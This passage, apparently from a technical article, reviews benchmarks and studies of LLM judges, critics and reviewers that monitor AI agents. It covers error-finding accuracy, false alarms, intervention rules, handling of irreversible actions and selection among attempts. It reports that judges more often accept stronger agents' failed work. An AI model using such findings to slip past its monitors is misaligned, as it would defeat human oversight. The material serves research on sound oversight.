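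The 81.6% is less impressive compared with what a judge could score without reading the steps. Based on the published shares and run lengths, a judge that labelled every step +1 would match about 63% of the human labels. A judge that knew only the outcome would match about 65% by labelling every step +1 in successful runs and −1 in failed ones. Nine of the 11 open models that Fan and colleagues tested scored below 65%. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, reached 68.5%.

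First errors are harder to find partly because the judge has to be right several times in a row. To place a first error at step 3 correctly, it has to avoid a false −1 at steps 1 and 2 and then recognise the error at step 3. If it were right 81.6% of the time at each step independently, it would do this in about 54% of runs (0.816³). This comparison is rough, because confusing +1 with 0 lowers step accuracy but doesn't affect the first error. Fan and colleagues suggest that first errors are also harder to find because an early mistake causes further errors, and it is easier to see that the later steps are wrong than to find the first mistake.

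Extended reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's first-error accuracy from 55.0% to 65.8%, but its score on steps only from 78.3% to 81.6%. It didn't help GPT-5.2, whose first-error accuracy was 58.3% without it and 57.5% with it.

Fan and colleagues also trained a judge on 800 of the labelled runs, rewarding it for step accuracy. Its accuracy on the other 200 runs rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five runs, so this result would be less impressive if both groups included runs of the same task.

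Rahman and colleagues ran a harder test, asking six models to name the step containing the first mistake in each TRAVERSE run. The table covers only runs with a mistake, 306 in software engineering and 541 in computer use. "Within three" means the judge's answer was at most three steps from the annotators'.

| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within three | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within three |
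|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |

No judge found the exact step of the mistake in more than 26.8% of the software runs or 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raises the best scores to about half. A random guess in a 28-step run, the average length here, would land that close at most a quarter of the time (7 positions out of 28). Using a judge's answer, a person could read seven steps instead of 28, but only if they knew which half of the answers to trust.

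The scores on AgentProcessBench look much better partly because the measures differ. Its first-error accuracy includes runs with no error, which a judge gets right by reporting none, while the TRAVERSE table leaves them out. AgentProcessBench runs are also shorter. Length seems to matter within TRAVERSE too, since GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 63.2% of its 38 flawed science runs, which average about 12 steps.

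Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2% on software more because it missed mistakes than because it named the wrong step. It reported a mistake in only 97 of the 306 flawed runs and named the right step in 22 of those 97 (23%). GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 251 runs and named the right step in 27% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, naming the right step in 82 of the 216 runs where it reported a mistake (38%). An engineer who wants better results from Claude Opus 4.6 should probably start by getting it to report mistakes in more runs.

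Newer models might do better than the judges Rahman and colleagues used, which date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Much of the recent progress on Who&When came from better models.

### False alarms and misses

The same answers show whether a judge can tell a flawed run from a clean one. Rahman and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged runs that are flawed, and recall, the share of flawed runs that the judge flags. On the 600 software runs, GPT-5.5 has a precision of 60.92% and a recall of 82.03%. It therefore flagged 251 of the 306 flawed runs (0.8203 × 306) and missed 55. Those 251 are 60.92% of all the runs it flagged, so it flagged 412 in total, and 161 of them were false alarms. It correctly passed the other 133 clean runs.

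| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed runs it flagged | 251 | 97 |
| Flawed runs it missed | 55 | 209 |
| Clean runs it flagged | 161 | 50 |
| Clean runs it passed | 133 | 244 |
| Wrong verdicts | 216 (36%) | 259 (43%) |

A judge that flagged every run would be wrong 49% of the time. GPT-5.5 raises a false alarm on more than half of the clean runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 misses more than two-thirds of the flawed ones. Gemini 3 Flash lies between them, with 101 false alarms and 116 misses, and is wrong about as often as GPT-5.5.

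Rahman and colleagues define a flawed run as one that contains an error, but elsewhere they write as if it meant a run that failed the task. In their full set of runs, the two often differ. The table uses the first definition because the prompt asks the judge to look for an error. Rahman and colleagues also describe the benchmark as a selection from the 2,518 runs, but it has 600 software runs and the full set has only 565. Neither problem changes the general picture, but the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

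F1, the score that Rahman and colleagues use to summarise precision and recall, hides how weak some of these judges are. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The best F1 is 69.9% on software and 88.2% on computer use, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges detect failure far more reliably in computer use. But 75% of the computer-use runs are flawed, compared with 51% of the software runs. A judge that flagged everything would score 85.7% on computer use and 67.5% on software, so the best judges beat it by only 2 or 3 points in both fields.

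Subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the flag rate on flawed runs, much as paired discrimination does, shows more clearly how well a model distinguishes the two. The difference for GPT-5.5 is 27 points on software but only 18 on computer use, where it flagged about 144 of the 180 clean runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is 15 points on software and about 42 on computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore a poor judge of software runs but the better of the two on computer use, which the F1 scores of 88.2% and 87.2% hardly show.

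Rahman and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained their own small judge, Scout, to label every step. About 91% of the steps in its training data are correct, so a judge that approved everything would have a step accuracy of about 91%. It would also score 0.5 on the average of recall on correct steps, $R_c$, and recall on wrong steps, $R_i$, despite catching no wrong steps. They instead used the product $R_c \cdot R_i$ on flawed runs, which is zero for a judge that approves everything or rejects everything.

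### Correlations that answer a different question

Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.814 between step-level and run-level accuracy across 20 judges. For each judge, they compare how accurately it judges steps with how accurately it predicts whether runs succeeded. The correlation means that models that are good at one task tend to be good at the other, which is expected when they range from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.2. It doesn't show how often a run with good step verdicts succeeds. Even with a correlation of 1, judges could be right about steps in some runs and about outcomes in completely different ones. Fan and colleagues also point out that judges with similar accuracy on outcomes, around 57%, can differ markedly on steps.

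ClawTrack's correlation of 0.466 comes closer to answering that question, because it relates the quality of an agent's steps to its success on the task. Wu and colleagues score each turn $t$ with the formula

$$s^{(t)} = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t)$$

where $g_t$ is goal alignment, $e_t$ efficiency, $i_t$ use of information and $v_t$ verification of results, each between 0 and 1. The process score is the average over all turns. A typical successful run has a higher process score than a typical failed one, by 0.945 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time. So a quarter of such pairs come out the wrong way round, which fits the mismatch between labels and outcomes in the other two benchmarks.

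Wu and colleagues call some of ClawTrack's mismatches lucky passes. In one, the agent got a perfect score for the result but a process score of 0.38, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer. They count a run as a reliable pass only if it has a good result and a process score of at least 0.60. However, the planner's note could still meet this threshold, because a turn with zero for verification and full marks for everything else scores 0.8.

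Claude Opus 4.8, the model that scores the turns, agrees closely with people. Three experts scored 50 turns from 25 tasks on all four qualities, and the model's scores correlated with the average of theirs at 0.912, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.851. The judges that can't find the first mistake in most TRAVERSE runs have a very different task. In ClawTrack, the model and the experts both read a detailed rubric written for the task. For a monthly sales reconciliation, the rubric lists the columns to match between the three files and the kinds of discrepancy to look for, and describes a good turn at each stage. The rubric's writer, usually a language model whose work people then reviewed, had the reference solution. Much of the difficult judgment is therefore already in the rubric, and the scorer only has to match a turn against it.

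High agreement here means that the model applies the rubric much as people do. It doesn't show that a turn with a high score helped the agent or that the rubric lists the mistake that matters. If somebody who knew the solution had written the billing task's rubric, it would probably include opening a stored record, and both the model and the experts would mark the planner down. Without that item, they could agree perfectly and all approve the note. Averaging three experts' scores also tends to raise the correlation, because it removes some of the disagreement between them. Nobody in the test had to search a whole run for the point where it went wrong.

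### Stronger agents' failures get past judges more often

The error rates above were measured on particular agents' runs and can change with the agent. In Li's study of software patches, the three judges accepted a median of 66%, 66% and 40% of an agent's failed patches, but the rate for individual agents ranged from 2% to 95%. To control for task difficulty, Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's test results and how much more often the judges accepted its failed patches than other agents' averaged 0.82 over the three judges.

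The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they became worse at separating good patches from bad ones as the agents improved. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same 250 issues. Experts had judged success in a separate set of runs by four web-browsing agents. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. This is the same direction as in the coding results, but four agents are too few for a reliable correlation.

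Li's data establish the association in these settings but not its cause. A stronger agent's wrong patch may look more like a right one, but Li tested two more specific versions of this explanation on software patches, and the results supported neither. If near misses were responsible, judges should accept more failures on issues that many other agents solved, but they accepted fewer. If the agent's confident closing message swayed the judge, adding it to the judge's input should raise the acceptance of failures, but the changes were between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

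These verdicts were on finished patches or whole runs, and Li didn't test step judges. Step judges probably have the same weakness, because a capable agent's mistakes should look more like the planner's note, which is fluent and plausible, than like an invalid command. If so, a step judge will probably become less reliable as the agents it supervises improve, unless the judge improves too.

The bias doesn't always favour the stronger agent. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark in AgentProcessBench, GPT-6 Sol as the judge scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower on the database check. Under the written policy, an agent may not call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation and GPT-4o did it much less often, but the database check ignores it. GPT-6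 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about a third of those rejections. Either standard is defensible, so the disagreement need not be an error by the judge or the check, but the judge's scores are still misleading about which agent completes more tasks.

A team might try to fix such problems by measuring a judge's errors on one version of an agent and correcting its scores for the next. The standard correction is

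$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{q_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{old}}}$$

where $q_{\text{new}}$ is the share of the new version's runs that the judge accepts, and $T_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{old}}$ are the shares of the old version's successes and failures that it accepted. Suppose the old version succeeds on 50% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 40% of its failures, or 65% of its runs. The new version succeeds on 60%. The judge still accepts 90% of its successes but now accepts 60% of its failures, so it accepts 78% of its runs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6). The raw scores show an improvement of 13 points, when the true improvement is 10. The correction gives (0.78 − 0.40)/0.50 = 76%, an apparent improvement of 26 points, because it divides the judge's extra leniency by 0.5.

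Li found the same effect with real agents. Across 20 pairs of old and new coding agents and three judges, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference between the two versions by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the scores with labels from the old agent raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the result worse in 59 of the 60 cases. An engineer who wants to correct a judge's scores therefore needs labels from runs of the current agent, because labels from its predecessor can increase the error.

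## Acting on a verdict that may be wrong

Suppose a judge flags step 3 of the billing run, and the people running the team know that some of the judge's flags are false alarms. They can respond in at least six ways, some of which lose much more than others if the flag is wrong.

| Response | At step 3 of the billing run | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The team halts and hands the ticket to a person | A sound run goes unfinished |
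| Go back | The planner deletes the note and tries again | The planner may replace a good note with a bad one |
| Ask for a reason or a cheap check | The planner opens one stored record | One database query |
| Continue and judge again later | The coder starts work, and the judge looks again before the reviewer submits | A second review |
| Keep an alternative branch | A second coder works on the assumption that the times are local | The computing time for the extra branch |
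| Use the score only after the run | The team makes several full attempts and keeps the one with the best score | Possibly a good attempt, if the judge prefers a worse one |

Asking for a check is usually better than asking for a reason. The planner can give a convincing reason for a wrong note, and the judge may well withdraw a correct flag in response. A check, such as opening a stored record, produces evidence that neither of them had.

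### When going back pays

Call a run doomed if it would fail without any intervention, and sound if it would succeed. Let $q$ be the flag's precision, here the share of flagged runs that are doomed. If going back rescues a doomed run with probability $g$ and ruins a sound one with probability $b$, the average change in success per flag is

$$q\,g - (1-q)\,b$$

This is positive when

$$q > \frac{b}{g+b}$$

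With $g = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so going back improves the chance of success on average even if four out of five flags are false alarms. With $g = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so going back lowers the chance of success for a judge whose flags are right 60% of the time. At that precision, going back adds an average of 26 percentage points per flag in the first case and subtracts 8 in the second.

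A check that takes little time or compute, such as a single database query, rarely ruins a sound run. If $b$ is 0.01 and $g$ is still 0.5, the threshold falls to 2%, so almost any flag that is better than noise justifies the check.

Precision also depends on how often the agent fails. A judge that flags 80% of the runs that will fail and 20% of those that will succeed has a precision of 80% if half the runs fail, but only 31% if one in ten does. The same judge could therefore help a weak agent but harm a strong one. The precision figures in the judging benchmarks, such as GPT-5.5's 61% on software runs, are probably too high for this purpose, because they give the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake, and some of those runs succeed anyway.

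Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a similar rule with different quantities. They run an agent on the same tasks with and without a critic that can intervene. If $p$ is the agent's failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of those failures that become successes with it, and $d$ the share of successes that become failures, the critic helps when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

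The two rules agree. If the judge flags a share $T$ of doomed runs and a share $F$ of sound ones, then $r = Tg$ and $d = Fb$, and substituting these into the second rule gives the first. But an engineer shouldn't mix the rules, for example by comparing a flag's precision with a threshold calculated from $r$ and $d$, because those rates already include how often the judge raises a flag.

### Waiting, and steps that nobody can undo

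If a step is reversible, waiting can improve the decision. Take 100 flagged runs, of which 30 are doomed, with $g = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$. Going back at once rescues 15 runs and ruins 7, a gain of 8. Suppose instead that the judge waits two steps, looks again, and flags 24 of the doomed runs and 6 of the sound ones. Going back is harder by then, so $g$ drops to 0.4. Going back on these 30 runs rescues about 10 and ruins fewer than 1, a gain of 9. Waiting is slightly better here because the extra evidence more than makes up for the two-step delay.

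If the step deletes the only backup, $g$ falls to zero as soon as the agent takes it. A later verdict might be more accurate, but nobody could use it, so the judge has to give its verdict before the deletion. The judge should also hold the action even when the chance of error is small. If a check takes a minute and a wrong deletion destroys ten hours of work, the check saves time on average whenever the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds 1 in 600.

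*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into an agent that browses the web. At each page, GPT-4o proposes several candidate actions and scores each one before the agent acts. The unused candidates go into a queue of at most four, and the agent can return to an earlier page to try one of them. Besides weighing the scores, the agent prefers safe actions early in a task, such as scrolling or following a link, and puts off those that might permanently change something on the website. It also puts off ending the task, since a premature ending can't be corrected either.

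Before the agent acts, a simple rule flags most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as possible permanent changes, unless the button has a label like "back" or "search". After the action, a second rule checks the network traffic and classes requests that send or delete data as permanent changes and requests that only fetch data as harmless. If there was a permanent change, the agent discards all earlier pages from its search and starts again from the current one.

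Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to change anything permanently. That would be poor precision for a rule that blocked actions, but here a false alarm mostly delays a harmless click. Failing to flag a permanent change is worse, and Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss unusual interactions.

Going back is risky on a website because the page may have changed, so the agent first retraces its steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If anything differs, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. This reduces $b$ without improving the judge.

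The agent succeeded on 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which take place on simulated shops, forums and other websites. ScribeAgent, the best earlier agent in the comparison, reached 53.0%. Other search agents that use GPT-4o reached between 19.2% and 37.2%, but Dihan and colleagues copied those figures from the original papers, which set different limits on search, so the comparison with those agents isn't controlled.

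Their test of the separate parts, on a subset of 155 tasks, is more informative. The table converts the percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Version of the agent | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% | 74 |
| With invalid actions filtered out first | 53.5% | 83 |
| With several varied candidate actions | 54.8% | 85 |
| With plain search and going back | 51.6% | 80 |
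| With tracking of permanent changes | 51.6% | 80 |
| With the rules for choosing safe actions first | 58.7% | 91 |
| With the trial run in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 |

Each row adds to the one above it. Letting the agent go back, on its own, reduced the total by five tasks. The rules for choosing among actions added the most, 11 tasks, while the second tab added only two, which could be chance. Tracking permanent changes did not change the total on its own, but the later rules depend on it. The full version generated more than three times as many actions per task as the simplest one.

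### Feedback while the agent is working

Vasudev and colleagues tested what happens when a critic interrupts an agent. They trained a small model as the critic on steps from question-answering runs, labelling each run by its final outcome. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a step from a failed run a higher risk score than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene at most three times in a run of up to 15 actions.

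Each kind of intervention was tested with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted to match actual failure rates, giving four versions. The table gives success rates without the critic and the range of rates across the four versions that use it.

| Agent | HotpotQA alone | With critic | GAIA alone | With critic | ALFWorld alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
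| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On the two question sets, no version beat the agent working alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25 points. The only clear gains came on ALFWorld, where agents nearly always fail, so an interruption can rarely turn a success into a failure. The largest gain, 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B, was close to the smallest difference the experiment could detect.

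Almost all the harm came from interruptions at the first or second step, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single rollback often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching, which triggered more interruptions. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, the agent scored 57% alone, 54% with the critic at its best threshold, 53% under a rule that allowed intervention only after step 5, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate as the critic's.

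The critic's labels may explain why such an accurate predictor helped so little. It learned from the outcomes of whole runs, so it could score well by recognising hard questions, which don't get easier when the last action is undone. More detailed feedback didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model explained the problem in place of the standard warning, Qwen-3-8B improved from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score alone, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

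Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on a critic. In their ALFWorld pilot, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain, and success rose by 4.7 points. However, $pr - (1-p)d$ is by definition the difference in success between the two sets of runs, so the rule will always agree in direction with the pilot that supplies its numbers. A better test is whether the pilot's result holds on more tasks. On the full 202, the same agent had a smaller gain of between 1.1 and 2.8 points. Luck also affects the rates, because an agent that solves one task in ten will often fail a second attempt at a task it solved, even if nobody interrupts it.

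Reviewing proposed actions has given better results. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a second model checks each tool call by a GPT-4o agent before it runs and can send it back for revision up to five times. Average success on τ²-Bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, but all of the gain came from one of the three kinds of customer service tested.

| Domain | Agent alone | With reviewer |
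|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42.0% | 40.7% |
| Retail | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| Telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% |

The reviewer's false alarms on BFCL's single-turn tasks came from objecting that tool calls were incomplete without results, even though it read the calls before they ran. This led to needless rounds of revision in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction that a tool call is complete on its own reduced the figure to 8%. On τ²-Bench, policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of all failures with the reviewer, while the share of failures from saying too much rose from 10% to 27%.

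Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer on BFCL corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct answers, a ratio of about three to one. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the agent is wrong more than 0.117/(0.368 + 0.117), or 24%, of the time. This agent was wrong only about 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the kind of task, so the reviewer should have made it worse, yet accuracy rose slightly. Ta and colleagues elsewhere define both figures as shares of all test cases, but the reviewer can't have corrected 36.8% of all cases when the agent got at most about 15% wrong. The accuracy gains are therefore better evidence than the ratio.

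Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measured the effect of reviewing particular kinds of step. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, the system randomly decided whether a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, would check it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. Comparing the final results of calls with and without review gives the average effect of reviewing that kind of call, including the harm from the reviewer's mistakes. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether each objection was justified.

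On τ-bench's retail tasks, reviewing a GPT-5 nano agent's calls improved its success, both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. Reviewing order cancellations and item changes clearly helped, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was inconclusive. For a Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing calls that read data had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing those that fetched account details helped.

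Sawarni and colleagues also used the 2,280 randomised runs to estimate what would happen if the reviewer always checked one kind of call and ignored the rest. They then ran each of nine such policies 456 times to check the estimates. All nine improved success in both the estimates and the direct runs, and for eight of them the direct result lay within the 95% interval of the estimate. A team could therefore use one randomised experiment to compare several review policies before trying the best ones.

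On ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the one tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). But the study examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if review did nothing, two or three groups would be expected to show a clear effect by chance, so the timestamp result needs a separate test.

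These reviewers may have done better than Vasudev and colleagues' critic because they objected to a specific call before it ran, while the critic warned only that failure was likely. In the Stanford experiment by Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer was also probably a much stronger model than the agents. The tasks and models differ too much to separate these explanations. Running one agent on the same tasks with a vague warning, a specific objection or no feedback would help.

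### Choosing among finished attempts

A team can avoid disturbing the agent by letting it attempt the task several times and using the judge to choose one attempt. The judge doesn't need to be as accurate for this as it does for intervening during a run. Suppose each attempt passes 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of passing attempts and 40% of failing ones. A team that makes many attempts and picks at random among those the judge accepts succeeds 77% of the time (0.54/(0.54 + 0.16)). Even if the judge accepted 80% of failing attempts, the team would succeed 63% of the time. Under these assumptions, selection helps whenever the judge accepts passing attempts more often than failing ones, whatever its precision.

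Vasudev and colleagues estimated the maximum gain from each approach on HotpotQA. A perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. A perfect judge choosing between two complete attempts would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this requires a second full run, which the critic does not need.

Fan and colleagues compared ways of choosing among eight attempts at each GAIA question. The outcome-only method takes the first attempt the judge predicts will succeed. One step-based method takes the attempt with the most steps labelled +1, and another takes the attempt with the highest share of such steps. The two-stage method keeps the attempts predicted to succeed, then uses the step labels to choose among them. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly out of 53, the total that fits their reported percentages.

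| Judge | Outcome only | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

The two-stage method beat the outcome-only method with every judge, by 1 to 8 questions. Step labels alone helped the two weaker Qwen judges, but not the DeepSeek or Gemini judges. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without any judge, got 26 questions right, matching or beating the two-stage method with two of the five judges. A perfect judge would have got 41 right, because none of the eight attempts was correct on the other 12 questions.

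The earlier evidence on inherited −1 labels came from the same test. Without those labels, the two-stage method answered two more questions correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2 (+3.7 points), but seven fewer with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking (−13.2) and three fewer with Gemini 3 Flash (−5.7). Even the drop of seven is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions changed in each direction. If seven went from right to wrong and none the other way, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided less than 2% of the time, but if twelve got worse and five got better, it would do so about 14% of the time.

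Inherited labels plausibly help here because they make the share of +1 steps reflect how early a run went wrong. With these labels, a selector that chose runs with a high share of good steps would be much more likely to reject the billing run, which went wrong at step 3.

Rahman and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter judge, Scout, partly for this kind of use. It first learned from written analyses that Gemini 3 Flash produced with the human step labels in front of it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Scout's own analyses when they matched those labels. For a run with at least one wrong step, the reward is

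$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,\mathbb{I}[\text{verdict on the whole run is right}]$$

where $R_c$ and $R_i$ are, as before, Scout's recall on correct and on wrong steps. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if Scout correctly concludes that the run contains an error, and 0 otherwise.

In a 28-step run with three wrong steps, an analysis that approves everything has $R_i = 0$ and the wrong verdict, so it earns 0. One that flags everything has $R_c = 0$ but the right verdict, so it earns 0.3. One that catches two of the three wrong steps and passes 23 of the 25 good ones earns about 0.73. Until Scout can find a mistake, the product is always zero, so the verdict term gives it something to learn from.

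A verifier earns the full reward of 1 for approving everything on a run without errors. About 55% of training runs have no errors, so always approving would average a reward of about 0.55. The verifier doesn't learn to do this because training compares several analyses of the same run, and on a flawed run, an analysis that catches a mistake without flagging everything scores higher than one that approves everything.

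To select among attempts, Rahman and colleagues scored each one by Scout's probability that the whole run was correct and kept the highest-scoring one. They used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with five attempts each, and 500 from SWE-bench Verified with about three attempts each.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scout selects | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro selects | 84.3% | 75.8% |
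| Gemini 3 Flash selects | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4, single attempt | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, single attempt | 67.4% | 76.8% |

Scout beats the best single-attempt result by 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench, or seven to eight tasks, and by 1.2 points on SWE-bench, or six tasks out of 500. On SWE-bench, it beats Gemini 3 Flash as the selector by only three tasks. Most of Scout's training runs came from command-line tasks, which probably explains some of the difference between the two benchmarks. Rahman and colleagues say that the tasks in their test of locating mistakes were absent from Scout's training data, but they don't say whether the selection tasks were. On BixBench, which Scout never saw in training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

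The experiment also doesn't show how much the step labels help, because it picks the winner by a score for the whole run. A model of the same size trained only on outcomes might do as well. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a larger reward model that judges coding attempts without running tests, reports bigger gains on SWE-bench Verified, from 51.6% to 62.0% with one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% with another. Both agents started from a lower success rate than those in the Scout test, so they had more room to improve.

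Like rollouts, selection needs a task that the team can restart, and it can't undo what the rejected attempts did, such as sending emails. It also can't help if every attempt contains the same mistake. If the planner wrongly wrote in every attempt that stored times are in UTC, the judge would have eight wrong repairs to choose from. Keeping several partial runs as alternative branches, as Xi and colleagues' search does, has the same limits but can save computing time by dropping weak attempts early.

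Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier like Scout could also flag a decisive error while the agent is working, so that the agent can back out, but they tested Scout only on finished runs. Whether live flags would help depends on how the agent reacts to them as well as on Scout's accuracy. A team could find out by showing the agent a random half of the flags and comparing the results.
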